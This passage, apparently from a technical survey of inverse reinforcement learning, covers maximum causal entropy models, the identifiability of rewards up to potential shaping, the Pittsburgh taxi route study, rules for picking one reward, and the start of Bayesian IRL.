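When actions have deterministic outcomes, the agent's choice of actions determines its path, but in a random environment the path also depends on chance. Ziebart and colleagues handled this in 2008 by multiplying each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

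Gleave and Toyer show how this can go wrong, with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route with one stopover. It can also try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a disaster worth −100. Without discounting, the safe route has a weight of e, or 2.72. A lucky shortcut has half that, 1.36, and an unlucky one has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut one time in three, although the shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, and that it almost never ends in disaster. No agent can behave like that, because an agent that takes the shortcut a third of the time ends in disaster a sixth of the time.

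The error also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the agent always takes the safe route. No values for the goal and the disaster can raise the predicted probability of that route above two thirds, because a shortcut that succeeds ends at the same goal and always has half the safe route's weight. Only a reward for the stopover can raise it further, so the observer would conclude that the agent likes the stopover, when it may only be avoiding the shortcut's risk.

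Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy the model maximizes. Causal entropy is the sum, over time, of the entropy of each action given only the states and actions up to that point. It leaves out the unpredictability of the environment, which the agent cannot choose. Maximizing causal entropy while matching features gives a rule for single actions instead of whole paths. Gleave and Toyer write the discounted version with three equations:

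Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, E is the expectation over where the action leads, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. These are the soft Bellman equations, which replace the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equations, where V(s) is the largest action-value in s, with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The soft value is nearly equal to the maximum if one action is much better than the rest, but is larger by log 2 if two actions are equally good. In the shortcut example, the safe route has an action-value of 1 and the shortcut has −49.5, so the agent takes the shortcut with probability about 10⁻²².

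An agent that follows these equations has a soft-optimal policy, which means it takes better actions exponentially more often but doesn't always take the best one. A more general version multiplies the action-values by an inverse temperature β before taking exponentials, and divides the logarithm by β. As β approaches zero, the agent's choices become uniformly random, and as β grows, they approach ordinary optimality. The equations above have β = 1, which in effect fixes the unit of reward.

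We can also describe a soft-optimal agent as one that maximizes its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Such an agent makes mistakes with positive probability, and the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested whether allowing for mistakes helps on a simulated helicopter. They made five imperfect recordings of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, then learned one cost function from them with maximum margin planning and another with maximum causal entropy. Controllers built from the margin method's cost function performed poorly under the true one, because no cost function made the flawed recordings optimal. The causal-entropy controller did at least as well as the recordings. The test favoured the noisy-agent model, though, because the mistakes were random noise around an optimal policy.

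### How well the constant reward predicts

Left and Right offer the same two choices, so their soft values differ by V(Right) − V(Left) = y − x, just as the ordinary values did, and

P(go Right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9(y − x)))

in either room. Under a constant reward this is one half. For a soft-optimal agent, the constant reward therefore permits only one policy here, tossing a fair coin at every step, because the bonus for unpredictability breaks every tie.

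Each sequence of ten choices then has probability 1/1024, or about 0.001, under the constant reward. The table compares this with the probability under y − x = 1 and under the best-fitting difference.

| Choices of Right out of ten | Constant reward | y − x = 1 | Best fit | Probability under best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.033 | none | approaches 1 |
| 9 | 0.00098 | 0.013 | y − x ≈ 2.44 | 0.039 |
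| 7 | 0.00098 | 0.0022 | y − x ≈ 0.94 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.00037 | y − x = 0 | 0.00098 |

If the agent goes Right nine times out of ten, the best fit makes the recording about 40 times as probable as the constant reward does. Seven times out of ten gives a ratio of only 2.3, which is weak evidence of any preference. After five out of ten, the constant reward is itself the best fit. None of the hard conditions could have given this answer, because they exclude constant rewards before the observer sees any data. (The probabilities depend only on y − x, an instance of a broader ambiguity that *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterizes.)

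However, the best fit is rarely exactly constant, even for an agent with no preferences. A fair coin gives exactly five Rights in ten only 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, an observer who accepts the most likely reward will attribute some preference to the coin. Six Rights in ten, for example, give y − x ≈ 0.45. The likelihood alone does not determine how large a fitted difference must be to count as evidence of a preference, so the observer needs a further rule.

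The constant reward can also be the best fit for perfectly predictable behaviour, if the chosen features cannot express the regularity. The agent that switches rooms at every step enters each room five times in ten moves. Its feature counts therefore match those expected from choosing rooms by a fair coin, and no reward for rooms makes the recording more probable than 1/1024. A penalty for staying put would explain the behaviour, but that is a reward on actions, which this observer has not allowed.

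Timing can also matter. Gleave and Toyer weight the log-probability of the choice at step t by γ^t, so that maximizing the likelihood agrees with matching discounted feature counts. With this weighting, the best fit to nine Rights out of ten depends on when the agent went Left. The fitted y − x is 1.90 if Left was the first move and 3.07 if it was the last. The observer therefore treats an early Left as stronger evidence against a preference for Right than a late one, even if the agent did not change in between.

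### When the behaviour is perfectly regular

For the agent that goes Right ten times out of ten, the likelihood has no maximum because it keeps rising as y − x grows. The probability of the recording is 0.033 when y − x is 1, 0.90 when it is 5 and 0.999 when it is 10. More recordings of the same behaviour don't help, since the likelihood of a thousand Rights out of a thousand also keeps rising. So although the noisy-agent model can handle the mistakes that left hard margins without a solution, it has no finite solution when the agent makes no mistakes.

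The derivation fails for the same reason. To match the observed counts, the model would have to give Left a probability of zero, but an exponential is never zero. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey assume that every action has a positive probability and mention that other cases can be handled by requiring the counts to match only within a small deviation ε.

Allowing such a deviation is equivalent to an l1 penalty. Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire proved this in 2006 for maximum-entropy problems in general, as Ziebart and colleagues reported in their 2008 paper. If the predicted count of each feature i may differ from the observed count by up to εᵢ, the solution maximizes

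θ·f̃ − log Z(θ) − Σᵢ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

Differentiating this expression shows why. At the optimum, the observed and predicted counts differ by exactly εᵢ for a feature with a nonzero weight, and by at most εᵢ for a feature with a weight of zero. The observer therefore gives a feature a reward only if the model would otherwise miss its count by more than the tolerance.

In the two rooms, let the features be the shares of moves that lead to each room, with a tolerance of 0.1 and no discounting. If the agent goes Right ten times out of ten, the model predicts Right 90% of the time, and y − x is 2.20 instead of infinite. If it goes Right six times out of ten, choosing at random matches the data within the tolerance, so the inferred reward is (0, 0). In general, the inferred reward is zero exactly when random behaviour would match the observed counts within the tolerance, whereas the threshold for zero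 in Ng and Russell's linear program had no such meaning. The l1 penalty still does not break the tie between liking Right and disliking Left.

The observer still has to choose the tolerance, and sampling error is a natural guide. The share of heads when tossing a fair coin has a standard deviation of about 0.16 for ten tosses and 0.016 for a thousand. With these as tolerances, an agent that always goes Right has y − x ≈ 1.7 after ten moves and 4.1 after a thousand. The agent is equally consistent in both cases, but the inferred preference is stronger after a thousand moves because the observer has more evidence that the agent makes few mistakes.

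### The margin as a limiting case

Suppose the observer shrinks the penalty toward zero without removing it. The reward inferred for a perfectly regular agent then grows without limit, but the ratios between its entries may converge. Results on logistic regression identify their limits.

Logistic regression classifies examples by giving each one a score, a weighted sum of its features, and turning the scores into probabilities with exponentials. If some choice of weights classifies every example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling up those weights always improves the fit. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that as the penalty on the size of the weights vanishes, the direction of the fitted weights tends to the one with the largest margin. The margin is relative to the size of the weights, measured as in the penalty, so an l1 penalty leads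 to the l1 margin and an l2 penalty to the l2 margin. An example classified correctly by a score of 10 adds about e⁻¹⁰ to the misfit, and one with a score of 20 adds about e⁻²⁰. When the weights are large, nearly all the remaining misfit therefore comes from the examples with the smallest margin, and the fit improves mainly by raising that margin.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that no penalty is necessary if the weights are fitted by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. The weights grow forever, but their direction tends to the l2 maximum margin. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, leads to the l1 margin instead, and methods with adaptive step sizes can lead to other directions.

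Convergence is also very slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. In the two rooms, a program that starts at (0, 0) and climbs the average log-likelihood per choice with a step size of 1 reaches y − x ≈ 8.2 after a thousand steps and 15.9 after a million. The size of the fitted reward then depends on how long the program ran, so it doesn't measure how much the agent prefers Right.

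These results carry over most directly to the 2008 path model, in environments without randomness and with finitely many paths. There the model is a logistic regression with one class for each path, and Rosset and colleagues extended their result to problems with many classes. The data are separable if some reward makes the demonstrated path strictly better than every alternative from the same start, which is the uniqueness condition applied to paths. As an l2 penalty vanishes, the direction of the fitted reward tends to that of the smallest θ satisfying

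θ·f_demonstrated − θ·f_alternative ≥ 1 for every alternative path.

This is maximum margin planning without slack, with the same required margin for every alternative. So when the agent shows no noise and the penalty is negligible, an observer who models the agent as noisy reaches the same relative rewards as one who demands a margin. Soudry and colleagues note that when the penalty isn't negligible, the fit is generally not a maximum-margin solution.

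The results are less secure for the causal model, because they assume that scores are weighted sums of features, and soft action-values generally depend on the reward in a more complicated way. This makes no difference in the two rooms, because the gap in action-values is 0.9(y − x) and an l2 penalty gives a reward proportional to (−0.5, 0.5), as the margin methods did. In larger environments, soft values approach ordinary ones as rewards grow, so a similar limit is plausible, but it would need a separate proof.

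Behaviour can also be regular in only one respect. Suppose an agent with three rooms goes to Middle and Right equally often and never to Left. The fitted rewards for Middle and Right are equal, and the gap between them and Left grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. With an l2 penalty, the reward is proportional to (−2, 1, 1) in the order Left, Middle, Right, which an observer who requires a unique best room could not infer because Middle and Right tie.

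### What counts as random

In the two rooms, a fair coin was the obvious model of an agent without preferences. Other environments allow several such models. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this in the 2008 paper with a small road map where three equally good paths lead from A to B. Path 3 leaves A by its own road, while paths 1 and 2 leave A together and split later.

The path model gives each path a probability of one third. It is compared with an action-based model used in earlier work on Bayesian IRL, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q*(s, a), where Q* is the action-value for an agent that acts optimally from then on. At A, the two roads have equal values, so each has a probability of one half. Path 3 therefore has a probability of one half, and paths 1 and 2 have one quarter each.

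Because their predictions differ, the two models can disagree about whether a constant reward best explains the same drivers. If half the drivers take path 3 and a quarter take each of the others, a constant reward fits perfectly under the action-based model, while the path model implies that drivers prefer path 3 by log 2, or about 0.69. If the drivers divide evenly among the paths, the path model implies no preference, while the action-based model implies that drivers dislike path 3 by the same amount.

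Ziebart and colleagues argue for counting paths because equally rewarding paths should have equal probabilities. They add that in the action-based model the most rewarding behaviour may not be the most probable, and that the predictions change for the return trip from B to A. This argument is good if drivers compare whole routes before setting off, but weaker if they decide at each junction. We cannot tell from the recordings alone which description is right, because either model can reproduce either split with a suitable reward.

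The causal model agrees with the path model here only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, path 3 has a probability of about 35%, because the extra choice on the other road comes one step later and is worth slightly less. The same effect makes a soft-optimal agent with a constant reward favour the rooms with more doors in any building where some rooms have more doors than others, since those rooms let it act more randomly.

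*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to large populations of interacting agents, describes the maximum-entropy choice as "the least biased explanation of the data". That description is fair for a given set of features and list of alternatives, but the observer chooses both, and even listing one action twice changes the result.

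### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the path model on GPS data they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained the models on a fifth of the rest, and tested them on the remaining 7,403.

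The features described the road type, speed and number of lanes of each segment and the kind of turn at each junction, giving 22 counts per route. Given the start and destination of each trip, the models predicted the route between them. To save computation, the researchers fitted the maximum-entropy model to a limited set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible one.

They compared it with maximum margin planning, the action-based model and a simple rule that predicts the route with the shortest estimated travel time. For the action-based model, they tried both the most probable route and the route with the highest total learned reward.

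| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips matched over at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

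The maximum-entropy model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that its advantage was statistically significant. In shared distance, it led maximum margin planning by 3.5 percentage points but the better action-based prediction by only about one point. Even the fastest-route rule, which uses no data about the drivers, shared 72% of the distance. The gap in log-probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the actual routes were typically about 2.9 times as probable under the maximum-entropy model as under the action-based one. But the paper is inconsistent about which trips the log-probabilities cover, since the text refers to the training trips and the table's caption to the withheld ones.

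The study is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but weaker evidence about the drivers' preferences, because matching the feature counts guarantees similar performance even when the learned weights differ from the drivers'. The comparison also omits a constant reward, which would have given every route in the set equal probability. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the log-probability comes from learned preferences and how much from narrowing down the routes beforehand.

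Besides the costs of turns and road types, the model learned a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for every segment. A taxi trip stops accumulating costs when it reaches its destination, so this constant favours routes with fewer segments. A constant can matter for the same reason in the two-room example when there is a door out.

Gleave and Toyer describe a more extreme case in Hopper, a standard test with a simulated one-legged robot. A fixed positive reward at every step until the robot falls, and zero afterwards, is enough to produce seemingly competent behaviour, because the robot collects more reward the longer it stays upright. Many IRL programs treat the reward as zero after an episode ends, and some network designs force all the learned rewards within the episode to have the same sign. Such a program can appear to succeed regardless of what it has learned from the demonstrations. For comparing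 existing methods, Gleave and Toyer recommend episodes of fixed length, in which a constant reward again favours no behaviour over any other.

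## What entropy regularization leaves undetermined

Entropy regularization is the bonus a soft-optimal agent gets for being unpredictable. With this bonus, an agent with a constant reward would go Right half the time in the two rooms, so an observer who knows that the agent goes Right 90% of the time can rule out that reward without any further condition. Many other rewards are still consistent with the agent's behavior, and a short formula describes all of them.

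### Every reward that fits

A soft-optimal policy satisfies π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows the policy but not the soft values V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that any function of states, ν, can take their place:

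R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)].

To check this, suppose that the soft values under this reward are ν. The terms in ν(s′) then cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + ν(s). The soft value of s is (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)), which equals ν(s) because the probabilities sum to one. So ν satisfies the soft Bellman equations, and since they have only one solution when γ is below 1, ν must be the soft value function. The list is also complete, because every reward that fits has this form with its own soft values as ν.

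With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so one number per state is left undetermined.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits an earlier version of this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). In their model, the agent always takes the best option, but the value of each option includes a random amount that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. Kang proves that if these amounts follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal agent with β = 1. An observer therefore cannot tell which model is correct by recording the agent's choices. An agent that goes Left one time in ten may do so by mistake or for reasons the observer cannot see.

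For the agent that goes Right 90% of the time from either room, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives

R(s, go Right) = −0.105 + ν(s) − 0.9ν(Right)

R(s, go Left) = −2.303 + ν(s) − 0.9ν(Left).

If the reward depends only on the room, these two expressions must be equal, which requires ν(Right) − ν(Left) = 2.197/0.9 = 2.44. Then y − x is also 2.44, as it was for the best fit to nine Rights out of ten. Soft optimality with a known β narrows the possible rewards from the half-plane y ≥ x, which ordinary optimality allowed, to the line y = x + 2.44.

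### Potential shaping

The terms ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)] are an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. At each step, they add ν of the current state to the reward and subtract γν of the next state. One step later, ν of that next state is added back, discounted by γ, so the two cancel. Only ν of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot influence, so shaping doesn't change how any two policies compare. Adding a constant is a special case, so with γ = 0.9, setting ν to 10 everywhere adds 1 to every reward.

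Suppose ν is 1 in Right and 0 in Left. The shaping terms subtract 0.9 from the agent's reward when it chooses Right and add 1 once it is there. This reward is not constant, but a soft-optimal agent with no other reward would still choose Left and Right with equal probability. So even when an agent behaves randomly, the observer can't conclude that its reward is constant.

Under ordinary optimality, rewards that differ by more than shaping can fit the same behaviour, as (0, 1) and (0, 0.001) do. Kang states that, for soft-optimal agents with a known β, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping.

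### Assumptions about the noise

We can multiply the reward by 10 and divide β by 10 without changing any probability. The 90% agent therefore has y − x = 24.4 if β is 0.1, 2.44 if β is 1, and 0.244 if β is 10. We can't tell whether it has a strong preference and acts carelessly or has a faint one and acts carefully. As the assumed β grows, the inferred reward gets closer to constant but never becomes constant.

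The recovered reward depends on the form of the noise as well as its amount. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces entropy with other smooth, strongly convex functions of the policy and finds that the recovered reward changes. For example, suppose the agent's objective subtracts half the sum of its squared action probabilities. The gap between two action-values then equals the gap between their probabilities, as long as both probabilities are positive. The gap is 0.8 for an agent that goes Right 90% of the time and 0.2 for one that does so 60% of the time, so the first agent's preference is 4 times as strong. Under entropy regularization it is 5.4 times as strong, and no choice of β makes the two ratios agree.

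With other kinds of noise, this gain disappears entirely. An agent that picks a room at random 20% of the time and otherwise makes the best choice also goes Right 90% of the time. From its choice frequencies, we can infer only that Right is at least as good as Left, so the consistent set is again a half-plane. If the agent breaks ties in favour of Right, this set includes the constant reward.

The observer also decides which behaviour counts as having no preference. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a variant that penalizes departures from a reference policy π₀ instead of rewarding unpredictability, so log(π/π₀) replaces log π in the formula. If the reference policy goes Right 90% of the time, the constant reward fits our agent perfectly, and an agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin counts as preferring Left. The usual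 form of entropy regularization is equivalent to using a uniform reference policy.

### A reward that copies the policy

The simplest choice of ν is zero everywhere. With β = 1, the reward is then the logarithm of the policy itself:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s).

In the two rooms, going Right gives a reward of −0.105 and going Left gives −2.303. The agent's average reward is −0.325 per step, which the entropy bonus of +0.325 cancels, so every state has a soft value of zero. The agent therefore gains nothing by reaching one state rather than another, and it would behave identically if it ignored everything after the current step.

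This construction works for every policy that gives each action a positive probability. It is the soft counterpart of the indicator reward, which gave the agent 1 for whatever it did. The log-policy reward is constant only for a policy that chooses uniformly at random, and even then, shaping provides non-constant rewards, as the coin-tossing example showed. So entropy regularization excludes the constant reward for most agents, but an observer can still attribute a non-constant reward to any of them without learning anything beyond their choice frequencies.

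Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, without using a reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood over a class of policies is equivalent to a standard form of entropy-regularized IRL whose candidate rewards are the logarithms of those policies, multiplied by 1/β.

The difference between the log-policy reward and a reward for being in Right matters when the environment changes. Suppose the agent chooses rooms by pressing a button marked L or R, and a builder swaps the wires so that R now leads to Left. If the log-policy reward is the agent's true reward, it will still press R 90% of the time and end up in Left, whereas if its reward is 2.44 for being in Right, it will press R only 10% of the time.

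### Rules for picking one reward

An observer who wants a single answer needs a rule for choosing ν. The table shows the results of several such rules for the same agent. Every reward in it gives R a probability of 90% with the original wiring.

| Rule | In Left, press L | In Left, press R | In Right, press L | In Right, press R | Chance of pressing R after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | 90% |
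| Pressing L pays zero | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Staying pays zero | 0 | 21.97 | −21.97 | 0 | almost 100% |
| Moving pays zero | −1.16 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 53% |
| Least squares | −2.08 | −0.86 | −0.98 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Reward depends only on the room (Left = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 10% |

The predictions can differ, even though shaping never changes the ranking of policies, because the shaping term depends on the next state. If the observer recalculated that term after the swap, all the shaped versions of one reward would give the same predictions. But a table of four numbers, one for each room and button, still reflects the old destinations.

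**Reference actions.** Economists usually fix the reward of one reference action in each state at zero. With β = 1, applying the formula to that action gives

ν(s) = γE[ν(s′)] − log π(reference action | s),

where s′ is the state that follows the reference action. These linear equations have exactly one solution, which then determines every other reward. Kang gives the example of John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, where the reference action is replacing the engine. The cost of a new engine is part of the model, so the researcher doesn't estimate it from behaviour.

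Kang calls this rule a normalization rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true for the original wiring, but the choice of reference action changes the prediction after the swap from 53% to almost 100%. The rule is therefore safest when the observer knows the reference action's reward, as with the price of an engine.

**Least squares.** Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the ν that minimizes the average squared reward, weighted by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This always gives a unique answer, which they call a canonical representative of the rewards that fit. In our example, it divides the agent's preference between the room and the button, so that being in Right is worth 1.09 more than being in Left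 and pressing R is worth 1.21 more than pressing L. Nothing in the behaviour supports this division. It results from squaring, which penalizes a few large numbers more than several moderate ones.

**Sparsity.** Choosing the reward with the fewest nonzero entries doesn't identify a unique one, because six rewards have two zeros and none has three. Four of the six are in the table. Of the other two, one gives −2.20 for pressing L and the other gives −2.44 for being in Left. An l1 penalty breaks the tie by selecting the reward that gives zero for moving, whose absolute values have the smallest sum, 2.31. Under this reward, the agent appears to like staying in Right and dislike staying in Left.

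Requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a stricter rule, because some policies have no such reward. Suppose the agent goes Right 90% of the time from Left but only 60% of the time from Right. The choices in Left require y − x = 2.44 and those in Right require 0.45, so no reward on rooms can explain both. A reward on rooms also can't explain an agent that stays put 90% of the time. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using least squares to make the reward depend on actions as little as possible. For the 90% and 60% agent, that gives a reward of 1.94 for being in Right and a bonus of 0.90 for changing rooms.

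Even when a state-based reward exists, it may not be unique up to a constant. For example, suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, Left and Right, and each room leads only back to the corridor. We can add 0.9 to the corridor's reward and subtract 1 from both rooms' rewards without affecting behaviour, because the agent always alternates between the corridor and a room. The observer can learn how much the agent prefers Right to Left, but not whether it prefers either room to the corridor. Two states are linked if the agent can reach them by different actions from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

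Adversarial IRL, introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, is designed to separate reward from shaping. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from a learner's, while the learner adapts to make its moves harder to distinguish. The classifier uses a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is supposed to be the reward and h the potential. Kang shows that if training reaches the exact optimum in a deterministic environment, the score equals log π(a | s), which the observer could have estimated by counting the expert's actions in each state. Interpreting g as the agent's reward requires four conditions: the true reward depends only on states, the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches the exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

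### Deadlines and changing rewards

An observer can distinguish some of the rewards in the table if the agent makes a fixed number of moves and collects no reward afterwards. On the last move, only the reward for that move counts. An agent rewarded for being in Right then has no reason to prefer either button and presses each half the time, while an agent with the log-policy reward still presses R 90% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that, under conditions the two rooms meet, an observer who knows the policy at every step can determine the reward up to a constant. Two moves are enough to do this in the two rooms.

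Their result assumes that the reward stays the same over time. If it can change, each state has a free number at each step, and the log-policy reward fits again. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes two rules for this case.

The simpler rule is to choose the reward that changes least often. Suppose an agent presses R 90% of the time until its last move, when it tosses a coin. A reward of 2.44 for being in Right explains every move without changing, but the log-policy reward has to change before the last move, so the rule rejects this copy of the policy. Shehab and colleagues apply the rule by working backwards from the deadline, explaining as many steps as possible with a single reward before allowing a change. They prove that this procedure finds the smallest number of changes.

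They tested the procedure on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes of reward. Given the exact policy, it found all five changes for each of ten random reward functions. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million recorded trajectories to do equally well. It found 3.5 changes on average with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The procedure thus misses changes when data are scarce, making the agent look simpler than it is, and even a million trajectories were too few for this small grid.

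Rare actions are part of the reason so much data is needed, because the formula uses logarithms of probabilities. Under Shehab and colleagues' bound, 1,000 visits to a room are enough to estimate the log-probability of an action the agent takes 90% of the time to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. For an action it takes 10% of the time, the bound is 0.75.

Their other rule assumes the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features. If each time step's reward is a column in a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Rank is difficult to minimize, so they instead minimize the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The nuclear norm substitutes for rank in the same way that an l1 penalty substitutes for the number of nonzero entries.

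For this rule, they learned a reward in one grid and used it to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood, under these predictions, of the behaviour produced by the true reward. Higher is better.

| Prediction based on | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
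| Unchanged policy from the first grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible score. In the grid with barriers, both rival methods did worse than reusing the old policy, so inferring a reward doesn't guarantee better predictions. But the test favoured the low-rank rule, because Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from two features, one for a home cell and one for a water cell. The result shows that the rule works when its assumption is true, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent doesn't know whether the assumption is true.

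### What the statistical guarantees cover

Belomestny and colleagues analyse an observer who estimates the policy from N recorded steps, then applies least squares. If the class of candidate policies has limited complexity and includes the true one, the squared error in the reward shrinks roughly as 1/N. When states lie in a d-dimensional space and the soft action-values have smoothness σ (roughly, σ derivatives), the rate is N^(−2σ/(2σ + d)), up to logarithmic factors. For σ = 2, the error shrinks as N^(−0.67) in two dimensions but only as N^(−0.29) in ten. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general, even if the observer already knows the shaping term.

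The guarantee is that the estimate converges to the least-squares reward. If our agent's true reward is 2.44 for being in Right, more data still brings the estimate closer to the least-squares row of the table rather than to the true reward. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that their rule selects a representative reward and does not remove the ambiguity.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It proves that, with n recorded trajectories, the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence between the predicted and actual behaviour both shrink as 1/n. Previous bounds on how well IRL fits the behaviour shrank only as 1/√n. The new result holds even when no reward in the class fits the agent exactly, and it doesn't require the agent to visit all states often. However, errors in the weights count only to the extent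 that they affect the fit. In the two rooms, adding the same constant to x and y leaves the fit unchanged, so the guarantee covers y − x but not the constant.

### States and actions the agent never visits

If an agent never takes an action, the action's estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Observers usually avoid this by assuming a minimum probability, as Belomestny and colleagues do in their analysis. For an agent that went Right in every recorded move, a minimum of 0.01 gives y − x = 5.1 and a minimum of 0.001 gives 7.7, so the observer's assumption determines how strong the preference appears.

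A true soft-optimal agent eventually tries every action, so it visits every state it can keep reaching if the recording is long enough. Rarely visited states are still a problem in practice, because the guarantee of Belomestny and colleagues weights the error in each state by how often the agent visits that state. If the agent visits a state once in a million steps, an error of 100 in the inferred reward there adds 0.01 to the average squared error. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the inferred reward is badly wrong in rarely visited states.

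Behaviour places no constraint on the reward in states that the agent cannot reach. Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards which fit the same demonstrations can have different optimal policies, though these may differ only in states that never appear in the demonstrations. Suppose the two-room building has a third room behind a locked door. The reward there could be a million or minus a million, and the agent would have behaved the same way. A rule that prefers small rewards would set it to zero, but as with the door out of the building, what that implies depends on the constant that the behaviour left undetermined.

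## Choosing a prior over rewards

Rules such as least squares or a reference action pick one reward from the many that fit. An observer can instead keep all of them and give each a probability. The prior, P(R), holds these probabilities before the observer sees any behaviour, and Bayes' theorem updates them in the light of a recording D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the recording if the agent has reward R. The result, P(R | D), is the posterior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach. It is appealing here because a prior might make the constant reward improbable without forbidding it.

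### From prior to posterior

For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use the action-based model that later competed in the taxi study, with an inverse temperature β:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

where Q* again assumes optimal behaviour after the first action and the sum runs over all actions a′. In the two rooms, the gap in action-values is still 0.9(y − x), so a recording carries information only about β(y − x). Suppose the observer gives x and y independent Gaussian priors with the same variance. Their sum is then independent of their difference, so the posterior for x + y is identical to the prior, however long the recording. Whether the agent likes Right or dislikes Left depends on the prior alone.

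Ramachandran and Amir fold the likelihood's denominator into an overall constant when they write down the posterior, although it depends on the reward. This leaves exp(β Σ Q*) times the prior, where the sum runs over the recorded choices. If no reward exceeds Rmax, no action-value can exceed Rmax/(1 − γ), and a constant reward of Rmax gives every action exactly that value. So with a uniform prior and the formula as printed, no reward has a higher posterior density than the constant Rmax, whatever the agent does. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, call this form of the likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. Later work usually keeps the denominator, including Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Bajgar, Abate and colleagues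 (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rest of this discussion keeps it too.

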